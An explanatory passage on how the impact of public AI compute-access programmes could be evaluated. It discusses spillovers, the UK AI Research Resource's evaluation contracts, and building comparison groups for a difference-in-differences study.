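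Spillovers complicate all of these comparisons. If winners publish a useful tool and losers download it, both groups improve and the gap between them shrinks, even though the programme has done more good. An evaluation of a German regional innovation scheme looked for spillovers by studying 231 subsidised firms, 3,069 other firms in the same regions and 2,099 in regions without a project, and found no measurable spillover to neighbouring firms. In AI, researchers might do better to trace spillovers through downloads, shared code and citations than through distance.

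### Whether any AI programme has begun such a study

No AI compute programme seems to have published a study of what would have happened without the access. The contract for evaluating the UK's AI Research Resource included a question about safer AI, but the reported findings rest largely on what users said. The order form on Contracts Finder lists "Experimental / quasi-experimental impact evaluation" alongside interviews, focus groups and process evaluation. These are headings from the government's purchasing system and don't describe the evaluation's design.

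Frontier Economics, the consultancy that wrote the review for UKRI, is carrying out a longer evaluation of the UK's public investments in AI research under a £499,060 contract (Contracts Finder, 2025). These investments mostly pay for projects and people. The evaluation covers spending since 2013 and runs in three stages, with the last report due in 2029/30. It could produce better evidence on AI grants, but the contract notice doesn't mention access to compute.

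The AI Research Resource's evaluators have at least established a baseline. A difference-in-differences study would need that baseline to cover researchers who never used the machines as well as those who did. If it covers only users, the programme could still build a comparison group from the next round of applications before it allocates the new capacity.
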